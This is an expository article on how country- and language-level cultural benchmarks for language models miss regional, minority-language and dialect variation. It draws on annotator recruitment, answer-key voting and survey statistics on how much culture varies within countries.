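# What country-level cultural benchmarks for language models leave out: regions, minority languages and dialects

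## What does a country-level cultural benchmark test?

A cultural benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers use to score how well a language model knows a group's customs, everyday life or norms. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People in nearly every country now ask them for help with letters, travel and family occasions, and good help often depends on knowing local custom. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where the flowers signify death. A general safety test would not flag this advice because it harms nobody.

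Researchers cannot observe a culture directly, so they use a proxy, an easily observed label that stands in for the culture. Most often the proxy is a country or a language. The choice of proxy determines whom they recruit to write and check the answer key (the answer or answers counted as correct for each question) and which line of the results table each question counts toward.

### One question from idea to score

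For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked contributors to think of scenes from their own lives. An AI assistant turned each scene into a question with four options, and the contributor could then try the question on a model and reword it to make it harder. One question was what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats, and the options included a tissue and a book. Singaporeans reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it.

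Five other people checked each question. Chiu and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, and required them to be nationals of the country who had mainly lived there before age 18. Checkers could tick several options, say that none was correct, or say that they did not know. A question stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, and 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions passed. These votes determined the answer key. For example, "tissue" counts as correct because at least four Singaporeans ticked it.

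The same question then appears in two forms. In the easy version, a model picks one of four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false and must get all four right, which lowers the guessing score to 6.25%. OpenAI's o1, the best model in a comparison that ended in early 2025, scored about 90% on the easy version and 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4%. Those scores are now out of date, but a weakness in the format still matters. Chiu and colleagues compared numerical representations of each option and of the country's name, and always chose the option closest to the name. This method scored 40.4% on the easy version without using the question, so a model can do fairly well on questions about Singapore, for example, by picking the option most associated with the country.

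The last step is to combine the answers into scores. The tissue question counts with the others about Singapore, and the published results merge Singapore with its neighbours into a Southeast Asian score. Each country has only 17 to 59 questions, so a single question can move a country's score by two to six percentage points. Nigeria's 34 questions make up the whole West African score. One of the published examples asks how young Yoruba people greet their elders (men prostrate themselves and women kneel). The Yoruba are one of Nigeria's many peoples, but a correct answer counts towards the score for Nigeria.

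The country label determines which people a question names, who votes on it and how the scores are grouped. The language label has no effect because every question is in English. Chiu and colleagues chose English so that they could measure a model's knowledge of Bangladesh, for example, separately from its ability to understand Bengali, which may be weak if its training text contained little Bengali. The voters' nationality mattered more than they had expected. Some questions about Welsh customs failed the vote because British checkers from outside Wales did not know the answer, so the team repeated the check with people living in Wales. They could recheck questions this way only for the United Kingdom and the United States, because Prolific had no finer filter for most other countries.

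### Which language belongs to a country?

Writing a benchmark in local languages requires choosing which language to use for each country. Three terms from linguistics help explain that choice. A language variety is any form of speech or writing that a group shares, whether people call it a language or a dialect. The standard variety is the codified form used in schools, government and most published text. A minority language is the language of a smaller or less powerful part of a country's population, such as Welsh in the United Kingdom.

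Language varieties do not always have natural borders between them. In a dialect continuum, people from neighbouring places understand each other, but people from opposite ends may not. The older rural dialects of the Netherlands and northern Germany form one such continuum. Labels such as "German" or "Arabic" hide this variation, and Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) point out in *Culture is Not Trivia* that they usually refer to the standard variety.

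### One language per country

The cultural track of XL-SafetyBench, by Choi and colleagues, covers each of its ten countries only in that country's primary language. The pairs are the United States with English, France with French, Germany with German, Spain with Spanish, South Korea with Korean, Japan with Japanese, India with Hindi, Indonesia with Indonesian, Türkiye with Turkish and the United Arab Emirates with Arabic.

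For each pair, a language model with web search proposed customs and taboos that an outsider might break, and a second model screened the proposals. Two native speakers then ranked those that passed. The final list has twenty sensitivities per country, of which five concern the law and the others come from areas such as gifts, food and mourning. Each sensitivity became five everyday requests, making 100 scenarios per country.

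Türkiye's list includes the taboo on throwing bread away. In the scenario, the user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing a plan that involves discarding bread. The model being tested writes its own reply instead of choosing from a set of options. Another model, GPT-5.2, judges whether the reply shows any awareness of the problem, and the country score is the share of relevant replies that do. Averaged over ten frontier models (the most capable available in early 2026), the score was 69.5% for the United States, 59.8% for South Korea, 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India.

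Türkiye's score of 38.5% depends in large part on whether a model notices a custom and mentions it unprompted, so it is not the share of Turkish customs that the models know. When Choi and colleagues asked about the same sensitivities directly, in short questions with no larger task, average recognition across all ten countries rose from 49.9% to 83.2%. The short questions also differ from the scenarios in length and framing, which could explain some of the gap. An automatic judge, GPT-5.2, produced the Turkish score, and nobody checked its judgments in Turkish. Human annotators agreed with it on 87.6% of 350 sampled replies, but the sample came from seven countries that did not include Türkiye.

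The country label guides the search for customs and determines where the annotators must have lived for at least 15 years. The language label determines the language of the request, the language the model must reply in, and the annotators' mother tongue. Every annotator also holds at least a bachelor's degree and has expertise in a field such as law, linguistics or computer science. The annotators rated how much offence a breach would cause, giving the highest rating to breaches that would strongly offend most of the population. A taboo that only one province observes is therefore less likely to score highly.

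Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, because they use a single language per country, they cannot tell how much of a score comes from the country and how much from the language. They repeated the test with English requests for seven of the countries. The average stayed at 47.5%, but models did slightly better in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, and slightly better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan.

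### Many regions, and rows for languages

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with 2,610 items about 51 regions in 14 languages. It defines a culture group as the population of a single country or region, and its annotators write in the local dominant language. One item, in Chinese, requires a model to work out which late-August festival the user has in mind and then recall what different flowers mean.

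In this design, each item received its country label only after it was finished, when GPT-4o assigned it to one of 51 regions and human reviewers checked the assignment. Fifteen volunteers of ten nationalities did the human share of the writing and reviewing, so most of those regions had no national on the team. Chinese annotators who had studied English, Spanish, Korean or Japanese covered those languages. GPT-4o produced some items by translating posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, into the target country's dominant language and reworking them, so an item about a foreign country may reflect a Chinese visitor's view of it.

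Lin and colleagues removed every item that all 15 of their model settings answered correctly, so the best score, 44.48%, is for a deliberately difficult set of questions. It is useful for ranking models but is a poor measure of how much of a region's everyday culture a model knows. The same setting's accuracy fell to 36.40% when the researchers translated the items into English. This is a much larger language effect than the one in XL-SafetyBench, and Lin and colleagues suspect that translation removes cultural cues.

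CulturALL reports results for 14 languages as well as for 51 regions. Serbian was among the easier languages and Japanese among the harder ones. Each language covers more than three regions on average, so a good score in one language can hide a poor score for a country that uses it. Some benchmarks use finer categories, including Global PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning that treats separate language varieties as separate entries.

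### How common are these proxies?

Three reviews have counted cultural benchmarks along with other work, each using its own rules. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 90 papers from 2020 to 2024. It reports that 37 used a geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used a language and 17 used both, but it is unclear whether the first two figures include the 17. If they do, 55 of the 90 papers relied on place or language; if not, 89 did. None of the 90 explicitly defined culture.

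In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 378 papers, more than half of them from 2025, and recorded the main proxy in each. Language accounted for 72.8%, countries or other geographical units for 22.2% and everything else for 5%. This later corpus comes mostly from the ACL Anthology, the central archive of research on language processing, and includes work on translation, where language is the obvious unit. The figures are therefore not enough to establish a move from countries to languages between the two reviews.

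Researchers know that the labels are coarse. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024, a sample they describe as illustrative. Nationality served as a proxy for culture in 36% of the papers, and 28% (about 16 papers) acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within the group. More papers, 40%, said they covered too few cultures. These problems need different remedies, because adding countries to a benchmark improves its coverage but doesn't capture the variation within the countries already included.

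### The practical case for countries

Benchmarks still use the country as a unit because it works tolerably well. Adilazuarda and colleagues call contrasting one region or language with a dominant Western one "sociologically problematic", but defend it as practically useful for showing what models lack. Nationality and childhood residence are easy to ask about and fairly easy to verify. Two annotators for each of ten countries come to 20 people, which a research team can afford. Using the same categories and number of scenarios everywhere also makes results easier to compare across countries, although it does not guarantee that the Turkish scenarios are as hard as the American ones.

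Some questions depend on the country itself. Laws on insulting a monarch, blasphemy or photography generally apply to everyone in a country, whatever language they speak at home. A quarter of the sensitivities in XL-SafetyBench are legal ones like these, and a national answer key is right for most of them.

Scores for individual countries have also revealed failures that a single overall score would have hidden. Choi and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 300 publications on model safety in which more than 90% of the work covered only English. Given how little work covers other languages, a 31-point gap between the United States and Türkiye is worth knowing about, even if its causes are mixed. Such gaps can also appear when models aren't tested in the local language. CulturalBench's questions are all in English, and on its hard version models averaged 57.9% on North America and 37.8% on the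 Middle East.

Smaller units would cost more, and participants are hard to find in some places. When Chiu and colleagues built their benchmark, Prolific had fewer than 30 active participants from Bangladesh, a country of well over 150 million. That was enough for a panel of five, but separate panels for Chittagong, Sylhet and the Hill Tracts, each with speakers of the local language, would have been very difficult to fill from the same pool.

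## Who drops out when such a benchmark is built?

Recruitment is only one of the stages at which a benchmark can lose part of a population. *BLEnD*, a test of everyday knowledge, is a good case for studying the others because Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) published their instructions to annotators, the annotators' demographics and the number of votes behind each answer. They collected 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and working life, and asked people in 16 countries or regions the same questions, in 13 languages.

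### Choosing the rows

Myung and colleagues started by choosing languages, some with plenty of digital text, such as Spanish, and some with little, such as Assamese. They also wanted at least one author for each language who spoke it natively and came from the place being covered. For North Korea, they settled for a South Korean researcher who studies North Korean speech. This requirement helps with quality, but a community is unlikely to be included if the team can't reach a researcher from it.

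Three of the 16 rows are regions within countries: Assam in India (Assamese), West Java in Indonesia (Sundanese) and Northern Nigeria (Hausa). The other 13 are whole countries with one language each. Spain appears in Spanish, with no row for Catalan, Galician or Basque. Ethiopia appears in Amharic, although more Ethiopians grow up speaking Oromo. Nigeria appears only through its Hausa-speaking north, so no row would cover the Yoruba greetings in CulturalBench.

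*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) fills some of these gaps by extending BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place for a public competition. The benchmark now covers the Basque Country in Basque and Singapore in all four of its official languages. However, it covers Sri Lanka only in Tamil, leaving out the Sinhala-speaking majority.

### Recruiting the people who answer

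Every annotator had to be a native speaker from the place and to have spent more than half of their life there, which rules out most immigrants. For eight countries or regions, Myung and colleagues recruited through Prolific, finding between 40 people (Indonesia) and 119 (the United Kingdom) for each. Each person answered 30 questions, and each question went to five people. For the other eight, they could not find enough people online, so they recruited five people directly for each, and those five answered every question.

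These small panels are lopsided. All five Ethiopians were men, all five Assamese were women, and all ten had university degrees. All five annotators in Azerbaijan and all five in West Java were under 30, and none of the eight panels included anyone aged 60 or over. The five North Korean annotators were all over 40, and three had spent more than half their lives, and so at least twenty years, outside North Korea.

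The online pools were larger but also biased. About 90% of the Chinese annotators held at least a bachelor's degree, and only one of the 59 had always lived in China. Only two of the 40 Indonesians and four of the 50 Iranians had always lived in their own countries, compared with 74 of the 86 Greeks. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators for a question sometimes came from the same locality. Their demographic tables cover gender, age, education and years of residence but not region, religion or mother tongue, so nobody can check how well the five Ethiopians, for example, reflect their country's variety.

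Other teams' panels look similar. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for automatic judges of cultural errors, 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men, and eight of the ten South Koreans were 24 or younger. Lin and colleagues' volunteers came from universities and industrial research labs. Some teams also select for typical members of a nation. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required both of an annotator's parents to be natives living in the same country, which excludes the children of immigrants. The screening for *VideoNorms* (2025), a test on video, included questions about whether people had grown up monolingual and whether they saw themselves as monocultural. All six annotators answered yes to both, and all were graduates in their twenties.

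Such rules serve the sensible purpose of making sure that annotators know the place. Recruiters can also seek variety. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), a test of Bangladeshi social interaction, relied on four Muslims and two Hindus because forms of address and kinship terms differ between the two religions. It had to over-represent Hindus on purpose, since they make up about 8% of Bangladesh's population and a random draw of six people would include two or more of them only about 8% of the time.

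### Writing the questions

At least two annotators from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions per topic for BLEnD. Myung and colleagues then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country or region. This filter lets them compare places on the same questions, but it also removes questions about the customs that most distinguish a group. It would exclude, for example, a question about how people celebrate Bihu, Assam's main festival. Bihu appears in the benchmark only because all five Assamese annotators named it when asked on which holiday families reunite.

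The wording of the questions also favors the majority. Typical questions ask what street food "people from Mexico" like, or which indoor sport is the most popular in Indonesia. These ask for the most common custom in the whole place, so a well-informed annotator from a minority might reasonably give the majority's answer. The guidelines also discouraged answers that distinguished between groups. Their example of an unacceptable answer was a sentence saying that part of the population finishes work at half past five and the rest at six. Annotators could list up to three short answers, so they could give both times, but they could not say who leaves at which. The guidelines also warned that overusing "I don't know" could lead to rejection of the whole task.

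### From five answers to one key

BLEnD includes a question about which language Mexican schools teach besides English. Five annotators answered, and each could give several answers. Four said French, two said Spanish, and one said Nahuatl, an Indigenous language with more than a million speakers. In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer with the most votes, so only French counts. In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if it contains any annotator's answer, so Nahuatl counts as well.

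A short calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that 10% of a population follows a different custom, that five annotators are a random draw from the population, and that each reports only their own custom. The minority custom wins a majority if three, four or five of the annotators follow it:

- three of five: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- four of five: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- five of five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

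The chance that at least three of the five follow the custom is 0.00856, or just under 0.9%. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. If the group differed from everyone else on all 500 questions, a majority key would include its answer for about four of them, and a key that accepts every reported answer would include it for about 205.

| Share of people who follow the custom | Chance of a majority among five annotators | Chance that at least one of the five reports it |
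|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 67% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 40% | 32% | 92% |

Hiring more annotators helps a minority only if the key includes every annotator's answer. With 29 randomly chosen annotators, the chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 10% of the population rises to 95%. Under majority voting, adding annotators makes the minority's custom less likely to be chosen, and with 15 annotators the chance is about three in 100,000. A larger panel identifies the most common custom more reliably, which is what a majority key is meant to do.

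Real panels depart from these assumptions. When a researcher's friends or people from one town fill a panel, a group from elsewhere in the country has less than a 41% chance of having a member on it. In each of BLEnD's eight small panels, the same five people answer every question, so if none of them belongs to the group, its customs are likely to be missing from all the panel's answers. However, BLEnD's multiple-choice key needs only the most votes, not a majority, so a minority custom can win with two votes when the other annotators disagree among themselves. This is plausible, since the top answer received an average of only 3.16 votes out of five.

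A stricter threshold, such as CulturalBench's four votes out of five, can also eliminate questions on which people differ. Under the same assumptions, a custom that divides people 70 to 30 would enter the key with the majority's answer 53% of the time and with the minority's answer 3% of the time. In the remaining 44% of cases, the question would drop out, and the benchmark would not record the disagreement.

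### What a wider key costs

Accepting every reported answer makes the test looser, because one careless reply is enough to add a wrong answer to the key. BLEnD's published answers for Iran, for example, include English as a language that schools teach besides English. The number of accepted answers also varies by place. The American key averages 4.4 different answers per question and the Ethiopian key 2.6, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This difference alone does not explain the low scores elsewhere, because Assam's key has the highest average, 4.7, and models still do worse on it than on the American one.

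A wide key stops a benchmark from marking minority customs as errors, but the score does not show whether a model knows those customs. A model that answers "French" to the Mexican question is correct under both keys, whether or not it knows that some schools teach Nahuatl. To test that knowledge, the question has to name the group, for example by asking about schools in Nahuatl-speaking villages.

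For the multiple-choice version, Myung and colleagues took the wrong options from other places' answers and excluded any that resembled an answer from the place in question. Nahuatl therefore cannot appear as a wrong answer about Mexico. But this protects only customs that at least one of the five annotators mentioned. A custom that none of them mentioned may still appear as a wrong option if it is common in another country.

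Researchers who study annotation have criticised majority voting more broadly. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of this research, describes it as a main point at which minority views disappear, and recommends treating disagreement as information. The review deals largely with judgments of toxicity and safety, where people disagree about values. Questions about school subjects or street food are more factual, but their true answers can also differ between communities. BLEnD's published files keep the vote count for each answer, so a user could give partial credit or separate the questions on which annotators agreed from those on which they split. However, the files do not link an answer to the voter's region or religion.

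### Spelling and quality checks

Before votes were counted in BLEnD, one or two annotators per place merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep" and deleted answers that seemed to rest on a misunderstanding. Most of these deletions were probably right, but a reviewer can mistake an unfamiliar custom from another region for a misunderstanding. Some Welsh customs similarly puzzled CulturalBench's other British checkers.

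Spelling can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In the 2026 version, Ousidhoum and colleagues had annotators list alternative spellings, such as "duren" for "durén" (the durian fruit). Software reduced inflected words to a base form, and the model's answer then had to match an entry on the list exactly. Such software exists mainly for standard varieties, so an answer in an unlisted local spelling is likely to count as wrong. Exact matching has trouble even with well-documented languages such as Persian. When one team in the competition asked people to regrade its system's Persian answers, the human ratings were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic ones. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose exact matching because software that compares meanings might treat a croissant and a slice of cake as the same breakfast.

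The last filters remove disagreement. For the multiple-choice questions, Myung and colleagues discarded any question on which every answer in a place had just one vote, since it had no typical answer there. If a question did not apply in one place, they discarded it for all 16. In the 2026 version, reviewers flagged for removal questions with more than one correct option. The remaining questions are ones on which each place appears to have one answer. One team in the competition, Pinetree, instructed its model to favour nationally prominent norms where regions differ, and finished third in the multiple-choice track. The result does not show how much the instruction helped, but it is consistent with a test that counts the most common answer as correct.

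### Six faults, and what smaller units would change

These losses have several causes besides the use of countries as categories. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate them. It examines 20 handpicked benchmarks and names six recurring faults, drawing on a view of culture as something that people practise, dispute and change, rather than a list of traits that a nation has.

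Their table shows which faults each benchmark has. It has 21 rows, although the text refers to 20 benchmarks, and several entries are tests of stereotypes or moral judgment rather than cultural knowledge. The right-hand column below covers how each fault might change if a benchmark replaced countries with smaller units.

| Fault | Benchmarks marked | With smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on online platforms with Western, urban users | nearly all | Remains, and may get worse |
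| Treating nations as cultures | 6 | Shrinks, but can return at the level of the region |
| Treating a few annotators as a whole group | 16 | Remains |
| Reducing moral reasoning to survey scales | 7 | Remains |
| Assuming that a group agrees | 6 | Shrinks where the disagreement is regional |
| Removing the context of a custom | 4 | Remains |

Only the second fault follows directly from the country label. Survey scales and missing context are problems with the form of the questions, and would be just as serious in a test about one village. Skewed recruitment may get worse in a regional test, since Prolific could not supply enough people from Assam, West Java or Northern Nigeria. A panel of five is also still small, even for a smaller population, because people in a region differ by age, class, gender and religion.

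BLEnD allows a rough check on the fifth fault, the assumption of agreement. Annotators in its three regional rows agreed no more than those in its country rows. The top answer drew 3.18 votes on average in West Java and 3.20 in Indonesia as a whole. Assam had 3.08, and Northern Nigeria had 2.78, the lowest of the 16 rows. This evidence is weak, because the panels are tiny and the Nigerian annotators also said "I don't know" most often, which lowers the count. It does suggest that dividing countries into regions will not by itself produce groups with one answer per question. On the question about family holidays, four of the annotators for Northern Nigeria named Eid and three named Christmas.

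The marks in the table are best read as expert judgments about where to look for faults, not as a count of how common each fault is. AlKhamissi and colleagues mark BLEnD for treating nations as cultures, but in the text they also credit it with combining comparisons within and between nations. They do not mark CulturalBench for assuming consensus, despite its four-in-five rule. They recommend keeping the country as one layer among several, alongside local, diasporic and transnational groups.

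### The builders' reply

Benchmark builders know about most of these problems. Ousidhoum and colleagues state that their use of "culture" is narrower than an anthropologist's, and that they kept to national borders to make annotation feasible. Covering regions would indeed require many more annotators. Five answers to each of 500 questions come to 2,500 answers per row, which takes about 83 people at 30 questions each. Dividing one country into ten regions would take more than 800 people, not counting translation and checking.

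In *Building Better*, Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024) surveyed 81 researchers who between them work on more than 70 languages with few digital resources. Respondents said fluent speakers were hard or impossible to find on Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They turn to personal contacts instead, which helps to explain panels of five young graduates. Some also pointed to a lack of funding for low-prestige languages, and to a reliance on standard varieties because well-funded institutions have more say.

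Recruiting through communities risks leaving contributors without proper credit. More than two thirds of the respondents had at least once worked on a language project without due credit, such as payment or authorship. A team that adds twenty minority languages with unpaid volunteers would improve its coverage at those volunteers' expense. This is a good reason to add languages slowly. It is a weaker reason for the other omissions, because a team that is already recruiting can record where annotators come from, or choose two of six from a religious minority, with little extra work.

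Some varieties have no settled spelling, and their speakers may not want one. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Of these, 65% opposed a standard spelling for their dialect and 59% opposed spellcheckers. Several said they want their writing to reflect exactly how people speak where they live. A written benchmark with one correct spelling would impose the kind of norm they reject. Listing many spellings would avoid this, but those spellings would have to be collected.

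Dialect speakers can oppose a standard spelling and still welcome language technology. In the same survey, 71% welcomed voice assistants that understand dialect, while 48% wanted assistants that also reply in it. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Speakers of Low German, a regional language with several proposed spellings, were more favourable to a standard than other respondents in Germany and Austria. The sample is not representative, since people volunteered and about a third were active in preserving their dialect. Blaschke and colleagues asked about tools, not benchmarks, so a team would still have to ask a community whether it wants to appear in one. For speakers like these, one workable design would ask questions in dialect, preferably as speech, and accept answers in standard German.

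## How much does culture vary inside a country?

A team deciding whether to split a country into regions needs to know how much the country's people differ from one another, and a panel of five is too small to show this. Most of the evidence comes from large international surveys that ask people how much they value family, obedience, work and similar matters. These surveys are an imperfect guide for benchmark authors, because most benchmarks test knowledge of practices, such as what people eat at a festival.

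### Splitting the variation

Variance measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. When the people come from several countries, the total variance has two parts. The between-country part reflects differences among the countries' averages, and the within-country part reflects differences among people from the same country. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between countries:

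intraclass correlation = between-country variance ÷ total variance

The share of variation that lies between countries is 0 if every country has the same average answer, and 1 if people in the same country all give the same answer but countries differ.

Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of equal size agree that children should learn obedience. Half of the combined population agrees, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the between-country variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The intraclass correlation, which is the between-country share of the total variance, is 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. A gap of 20 percentage points, which most readers would consider a clear national difference, therefore accounts for only 4% of the variance.

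### Values differ mostly between compatriots

Much of this research builds on the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared countries using surveys of IBM staff from 1967 to 1973. In his 1980 book, he scored countries on four dimensions: individualism, acceptance of unequal power ("power distance"), discomfort with uncertainty, and how much people value success and competition over care and quality of life ("masculinity"). Hofstede acknowledged that country of residence accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in individual answers. Gerhart and Fang later reanalyzed the same data and found that it accounted for 1–7%, depending on the question.

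These low figures partly reflect measurement error. People misread questions or answer differently on different days, and this noise counts as variation within countries, so the true share of variation between countries is probably somewhat higher.

In *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions or close equivalents. When they sorted the results into 32 countries or groups of countries, 16–21% of the variance lay between them and 79–84% within them. They concluded that country is often a poor proxy for culture.

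The 79–84% measures how much samples from the same country differ, not how much individuals do, because each data point is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of students or managers. Those samples came from different decades, occupations and research teams. Taras and colleagues also treated the Arab countries as one unit and all of Africa except South Africa as another, so the figure counts a difference between two Arab countries as variation "within a country".

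Taras and colleagues also looked for ways of grouping people that explain differences in values better than country does. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. For masculinity, however, country explained more of the variance than occupation did (18.5% against 12.8%). They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. Some of their other alternatives, such as economic freedom and corruption, are properties of countries. The success of these alternatives is weaker evidence against grouping people by country, since it suggests that national conditions affect people's values.

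A low intraclass correlation can also arise because people in different countries largely agree, so it does not mean that each country is deeply divided. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values are most important. They used three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and representative samples from 62 countries (84,887).

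### Regions and ethnic groups

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured cultural distances between regions as well as between countries. They used answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries to the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in each country the same questions. For each question, they divided the variance between two groups by the total variance, then averaged the results over all questions. A distance of 0 means that two groups give the same spread of answers, and 1 means that everyone within a group gives the same answer to each question, but the two groups' answers always differ.

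| Comparison | Cultural distance |
|---|---|
| Regions of the United States (average) | 0.01 |
| United States and Canada | 0.026 |
| United States and Great Britain | 0.046 |
| Regions of China (average) | 0.05 |
| Regions of the European Union (average) | 0.09 |
| Regions of India (average) | 0.11 |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 |
| United States and China | 0.150 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 |

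On this measure, two Indian regions differ on average about as much as the United States and Japan. One row for India in a results table therefore covers far more variation in values than one row for the United States. Small samples cannot explain this difference between the countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues included only regions with at least 100 respondents, and with 100 people in each region, their formula would give a distance of about 0.01 by chance. That is as large as the American figure but far below the Indian one.

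Cultural differences between ethnic groups within a country are smaller, on average, than differences between countries. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, studied 76 countries, identifying groups by home language in some, such as Zambia, and by reported ethnicity in others, such as Venezuela. About 1–2% of the variance in a country's survey answers lay between its ethnic groups. The share between countries was about five times as large.

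Ethnicity was still a statistically significant predictor of answers to 43% of the questions after adjusting for age, sex, education and income, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The two results are compatible because a survey of 1,500 people can detect a difference that explains very little of the total variance. The proportion was much higher in South Asia (67%) and sub-Saharan Africa (62%) than in Western Europe (31%) or Latin America (17%). The American Economic Association's summary of the later published version lists India and Thailand among the few countries where ethnicity has a stronger influence on values.

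Cultural differences within a country can have serious consequences even when they are small on average. Desmet and colleagues found that civil conflict was more likely where ethnic and cultural divisions coincided. A more recent analysis of 95 countries, *Geographically Segregated Culture is associated with Lower Mobility, Weaker Democracy*, found that cultural distances between regions had a more robust link to conflict than those between ethnic groups, which were mostly harmless. These findings are correlations, and they disagree about ethnicity, but both are reasons to look at differences within countries.

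### The case for the nation

Defenders of national comparisons ask whether a region resembles the rest of its country more than it resembles regions abroad. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, tested this with 299 regions in 28 countries in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, East and Southeast Asia, and the English-speaking world. They averaged each region's answers to 26 questions about values, then used a computer to group regions with similar averages, ignoring national borders. The groups largely matched nations. Even in Africa, where colonial powers drew many borders with little regard for language or culture, 58 of 64 regions grouped with the rest of their country.

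This is good evidence that nations matter, but it does not show that they are uniform. Regions of a country can be culturally far apart and still group together if other countries are farther away. The sample also excluded India, where Muthukrishna and colleagues found large cultural distances between regions. Minkov and Hofstede chose their 26 questions by trial and error, which may have favoured questions that separate nations well.

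Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, criticises the use of administrative regions. If a country has two very different ethnic groups, each spread evenly across two regions, both regions will have the same average, and comparing them will miss the difference between the groups. The number of regions also has little to do with diversity. Minkov and Hofstede used twelve regions for Rwanda, which is small and fairly homogeneous, and five for Ethiopia.

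Van Pinxteren therefore repeated the analysis with ethnolinguistic groups, using 2014 and 2015 data from the Afrobarometer, a survey of political and social attitudes. Of 187 groups in 26 countries south of the Sahara, 126 (67%) clustered with others from their country. In the five countries that both analyses covered, 87% of administrative regions and 63% of ethnolinguistic groups did so. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys asked different questions. Many of the Afrobarometer's questions are about democracy and government, and people living under the same government may answer them similarly.

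The results varied widely by country: all nine groups in Botswana clustered together, while Zambia's four groups fell into four different clusters. The Ewe, who live on both sides of the border between Ghana and Togo, show how national and older ties can coexist. Ewe in Ghana clustered with other Ghanaians, including the Akan and Ga. Ewe in Togo clustered with two other Togolese groups and with the Adja and Fon of Benin.

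In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend country-level comparison more broadly. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to measure. Averaging many people's answers removes random variation and leaves the group's central tendency, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town and region, nationality explained most of the variation between those averages. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained very little beyond nationality.

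Regions can be useful units even if nations are too. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* uses data from 18,768 people in 60 Russian regions. The regional averages formed a scale from individualism to collectivism that was related to wealth, much like the one researchers find between countries. A researcher could therefore treat Russia as one unit when comparing it with Japan, and as 60 regions when studying differences among Russians.

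### How both sides can be right

The critics' and defenders' figures look contradictory, but they can come from the same data. Suppose that the variance in some value adds up to 100 units, with 10 between countries, 3 between regions of the same country and 87 between people in the same region. Nationality accounts for 10% of the variation between individuals. Now suppose that researchers survey 100 people in each region and compare the regional averages:

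- differences between people mostly cancel out, leaving 87 ÷ 100 = 0.87 units
- the regional averages vary by 10 + 3 + 0.87 = 13.87 units
- nationality accounts for 10 ÷ 13.87 = 72% of that variation

Akaliyski and colleagues emphasise figures like the 72%, and their critics emphasise figures like the 10%. Both are correct descriptions of the same people.

This also helps explain why Taras and colleagues found a low national share even though they too used averages. A sample from a whole town mixes lawyers with construction workers, so differences between occupations largely average out. If one sample contains managers and another contains factory workers, those differences remain and count as variation within the country.

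Country averages can also be precise when nationality explains little about individuals. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured averages that reflects real differences between countries and not the luck of who took part. For an intraclass correlation ρ and n randomly chosen people per country, it is:

reliability = nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 100 people per country, the reliability is 10 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.92. Researchers could therefore rank countries with some confidence, even though 90% of the variance lies within them. The table shows how reliability changes with the number of people. An intraclass correlation of 0.02 is at the upper end of what Desmet and colleagues found for ethnic groups.

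| People per group | Intraclass correlation 0.02 | Intraclass correlation 0.1 | Intraclass correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
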